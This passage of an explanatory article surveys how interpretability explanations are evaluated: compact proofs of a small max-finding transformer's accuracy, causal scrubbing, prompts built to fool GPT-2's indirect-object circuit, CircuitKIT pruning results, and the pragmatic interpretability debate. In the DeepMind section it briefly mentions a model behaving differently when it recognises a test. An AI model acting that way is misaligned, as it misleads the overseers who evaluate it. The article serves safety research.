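Their first proof that uses the mechanism needs far fewer cases because the head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each position. Take the input 12, 25, 40, 7. The largest number is 40, and the last number, 7, matters separately because the model answers from that position. The program checks simpler inputs in which only one other number occurs, such as 12, 12, 40, 7 and 25, 25, 40, 7. If the model gets all of these right, it must also get the original right, because a mixture of 12 and 25 cannot push the output further towards a wrong answer than the worse of the two would alone. The program therefore checks at most 64³ (about 262,000) combinations of largest, last and other number, assuming the least favourable order for each.

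Proofs that take less computation use more of the explanation. Since attention depends mainly on a number's size, a program can put all numbers well below the largest into one group and assume the most harmful of them is present. It can also replace the full table of attention scores with a single pattern that rises with the number's size.

| Proof | Accuracy proved | Operations (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
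| Brute force | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Largest, last and one other number | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Small numbers grouped together | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, with simplified attention and direct connection | 61.0% | 2 million |
| The same, with cheaper limits on the errors | 28.3% | 2 million |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force and loses less than five percentage points. The last two reduce the computation needed to check the attention scores and the direct connection from the last number to the output. They save little overall, because the program still has to calculate in full what the head copies for every number.

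Gross and colleagues also counted how many values each proof leaves unexplained. Brute force leaves about a billion, one for each of the 64 possible answers on every input. The second proof leaves about 16,000, and the shorter ones leave between 4,000 and 8,000. Shorter proofs therefore tended to reflect more understanding of the model, which is consistent with using length to measure understanding.

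### Why a false explanation cannot prove a false bound

The explanation only determines which cases the program groups together and which parts of the model it approximates. The program still has to calculate from the weights how far the real model could depart from the approximation, and it allows for that much error. If someone claimed that the head attends to the smallest number, a program built on this claim could guarantee hardly any correct answers, so it would return a true but useless percentage near zero.

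Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that sets the unexplained parts of the model to their most damaging values. Li and Janson's optimal ablation instead does as little damage as possible. Assuming the most damaging values prevents the kind of cancellation that let a false hypothesis recover 100% of the loss in Scheurer and colleagues' adding program.

Proofs are also an attractive target for automated interpretability. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross told Daniel Filan (2025) that a powerful optimiser could not cheat against such a target, whereas it is hard to know how far to trust a language model's written descriptions of neurons. No search can inflate the accuracy proved, but one could still find a short, tight proof that no person can follow, and the score would not penalise it. The score also leaves out the work of finding the proof, because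 length measures only how long the proof takes to check.

A proof of average accuracy, like average loss, can miss failures on rare inputs. A model with a proven accuracy of 95.3% could still fail disastrously on the remaining inputs. Gross said that the same proof strategy could be used to give dangerous inputs more weight, or to try to prove that no failing input exists. He warned that the resulting bounds might be much worse.

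Gross and colleagues tested whether tighter bounds go with more faithful explanations by comparing models under proofs of the same length. These proofs assumed that a single pattern accounts for the head's attention, which was more accurate for some of the 151 models than for others. The bounds were tighter where the assumption was more accurate, and for one type of proof, its accuracy accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness. Some relationship was almost guaranteed, because whatever the pattern misses adds error to the proof. Comparing rival explanations would be a better test, and later work did this on a different task.

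### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle to short proofs is the part of the model that seems to do nothing. When Gross and colleagues zero-ablated the part of the attention calculation that depends on a number's position, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. A researcher running an ordinary ablation study would conclude that this part is irrelevant, but a proof has to show that it cannot hurt performance on any input, including inputs where all the small errors add up in the same direction.

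Suppose a calculation contains 10,000 errors of 0.01, each equally likely to be positive or negative. They will mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 1. But if they all had the same sign, the total would be 100, and a proof has to allow for that unless it checks the signs, which takes the computation that the proof was supposed to save.

This happened with the attention scores, which come from multiplying four matrices. A single pattern approximates their product very well. But when the researchers avoided the multiplication by approximating each matrix separately, their upper bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

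Sometimes a better argument recovers part of the loss. Suppose one part of a model adds 5 to the right answer's score on input A and subtracts 5 on input B, while another part does the opposite. The total is always 0, but a program that takes the worst case of each part separately gets −10, because it combines the first part's effect on B with the second part's effect on A. Moving the shared variation into one of the two parts before taking the worst cases avoids this. In the proof that groups small numbers together, this raised the proven accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

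A bound may therefore be loose because the explanation is wrong, or because the explanation is right about everything that matters but the remaining errors cancel in a way that no compact proof can show. Compact proofs are a demanding test, and failing it is a poor reason to reject an explanation.

### Larger inputs and other networks

The proof based on the largest, last and one other number remained practical for longer inputs. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, it took under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%. Brute force would take about 10²¹ times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020.

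*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used the method to compare two explanations of the same networks. These networks learn to combine two elements of a mathematical group, for example by working out which single rotation equals two rotations in succession. According to an earlier explanation, each neuron responds identically to all elements within certain subsets, so a proof should need to check only one element from each. But the explanation left so much about the neurons unspecified that the proof could not guarantee any accuracy in the worst case. The new explanation describes an idealised network whose symmetry lets a program check its accuracy in a single run. The proof then bounds how far the real network departs from the idealised one, which gave useful accuracy bounds for most of the trained networks. The proofs showed, without requiring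 a choice of ablation, that the earlier explanation left out something important, though it was not necessarily false.

Proofs about language models are much further off. In March 2025, Gross was working on proofs based on crosscoders, which break a model's activations at several layers into shared features. He expected that the bounds would almost certainly be vacuous unless there were nearly as many features as pieces of data. He planned to use the sizes of the error terms to find feature interactions that the explanation had missed, even without a complete proof.

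The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the original work, is more pessimistic: in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, it calls provable guarantees for large neural networks "unworkable as a long-term goal". ARC wants to replace them with mathematical arguments that assume unexplained parts behave typically, not as badly as possible. That would solve the problem of small errors adding up, but such arguments can be wrong, so they would lose the protection that proofs give against false explanations.

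### Designing prompts that fool the model

After the first causal scrubbing experiments, one of the researchers proposed a way to use scores without knowing what a given percentage means. Researchers would still search for explanations with a high score, but they would judge the result by a separate practical test, such as whether it helps them construct inputs that make the model fail or tell which of two mechanisms the model is using. Developers already treat language models this way, training them to predict text but judging them largely by what they can write. The proposal also limits the damage from Goodhart's law, because the search never optimises the final test.

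Wang and colleagues had tried something similar with the indirect-object circuit. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by discarding the name that occurs twice, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. They inserted a sentence that repeated it, as in "John and Mary went to the store. Mary had a good day ...". The model then ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%.

The prediction could easily have failed, so its success is real evidence that repetition matters, but it is little evidence about the roles of the 26 heads. A model that relied only on which name was repeated would have had to guess and been wrong about half the time, so GPT-2 small must also use other information. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit. A practical test measures an explanation's value only if it includes a comparison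 with what people can do without the explanation.

### Using circuits to change a model

In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) made such comparisons for three ways of modifying a model. They introduce CircuitKIT, a software library that finds circuits, scores them and uses them to guide changes to a model. Their results come from a larger companion audit, *Faithfulness is not actionability*.

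The first change was pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller. They removed 30% of the heads and MLP layers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, starting with those each method ranked least important. They then measured the pruned model's accuracy on yes/no questions about short passages, where the original model scored 75.5%, and its perplexity on general text, where the original scored 11. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

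| Ranking | Share of accuracy kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor (standard pruning method) | 102.7% | 94 |
| IBCircuit | 98.6% | 156 |
| EAP-GP | 92.7% | 56 |
| EAP | 86.6% | 90 |
| EAP-IG | 57.1% | 36 |
| Random | 51.9% | 340,000 |
| CD-T | 50.2% | 1,407 |
| Weight size (standard pruning method) | 50.1% | 3,335 |

The five methods named by initials search for circuits. Three of them worked well, but the standard Taylor method, which estimates how much removing each part would change the loss, did even better on the questions. Across the ten rankings in the audit, circuits with higher faithfulness scores tended to be worse guides to pruning, with a Spearman correlation of −0.78. These faithfulness scores used activations from corrupted prompts.

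The practical measures also disagree with each other. The model pruned with EAP-IG kept 57.1% of its original accuracy, which means it got only 43% of yes/no questions right, worse than guessing. Yet the same model was the best of all at predicting general text.

Seth and colleagues then used the rankings to choose which parts of the model kept higher precision during quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory. The same faithfulness score did not predict how much accuracy the model retained, but a score based on zero ablation did, with a correlation of 0.73 across nine rankings. Seth and colleagues suggest that setting activations to zero resembles the damage from quantization more closely than swapping them does.

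For the third change, they trained the model on 500 more of the yes/no questions, changing only 30% of its weights. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 69.7% when they chose the weights with IBCircuit and to 66.7% when they chose them at random, a difference of nine answers on 300 test questions. The starting figure is lower than before because this experiment measured accuracy differently. Over 16 combinations of method and model, circuits were on average no better than random choices. Training only some of the weights did protect the model's general ability, but a random 30% protected it about as well.

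These experiments are narrow. Each used a single random seed, and Seth and colleagues warn that the −0.78 result comes from one model and one task. It was the clearest case in a wider audit, where the correlation between faithfulness and pruning changed sign from task to task. The evidence supports their conclusion that a faithfulness score doesn't predict the effects of acting on a circuit, but not the stronger claim that faithful circuits are bad guides to where to act.

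Failure at pruning doesn't show that a circuit is a false explanation either. A circuit for answering questions need not include the components that keep the model's sentences grammatical, but removing them would ruin its answers. Other tasks depend more directly on an explanation's content. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) breaks a classifier's computation into interpretable features, and a person then removes those that should be irrelevant, such as gender in a classifier meant to identify professions. This improved the classifier on new data. The person has to know what the features represent to choose which to remove, so the method's success is better evidence of understanding than a good result from pruning.

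### The dispute over pragmatic interpretability

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the field should measure progress mainly by practical tests. The team proposed shifting from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems that matter for AI safety, using measurable tasks as stand-ins. For example, researchers might try to stop a model from behaving differently when it recognises a test. They could still examine and alter activations, but would quickly learn whether this helped. The case for this approach is strongest if powerful AI arrives soon, because full understanding may take too long, and researchers without such feedback can spend years on explanations that turn out to be useless.

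A critic objected in 2026 that this approach combines learning how a model works with improving a chosen result, two goals that need separate measures. Work on a model's internals takes extra effort but has to compete with simpler methods, such as prompting, that don't require understanding the model. If results on the task decide which projects continue, the critic expects researchers to stop asking whether they have learned anything. The task score would then have the same problem as a faithfulness score, because people would be optimising a stand-in for understanding.

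The critic's example is natural language autoencoders, which use one language model to describe another's activations in words. Their developers acknowledge that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and that the description may include things the activation doesn't contain. The critic concludes that the method may fail both to provide understanding and to help people catch dangerous behaviour. The first claim is hard to dispute if understanding means knowing the mechanism. Researchers can test the second by measuring how often the descriptions are wrong and whether they help despite the errors.

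Comparisons with simple baselines address part of the objection. Without the comparison to randomly chosen weights, Seth and colleagues' 69.7% would have looked like a success for the circuit. But a method can beat every baseline for reasons other than those its inventors give. ROME can change what a model says about the Eiffel Tower by editing a layer that doesn't seem to store the fact, and it would get a perfect score on a test of whether the edit worked.
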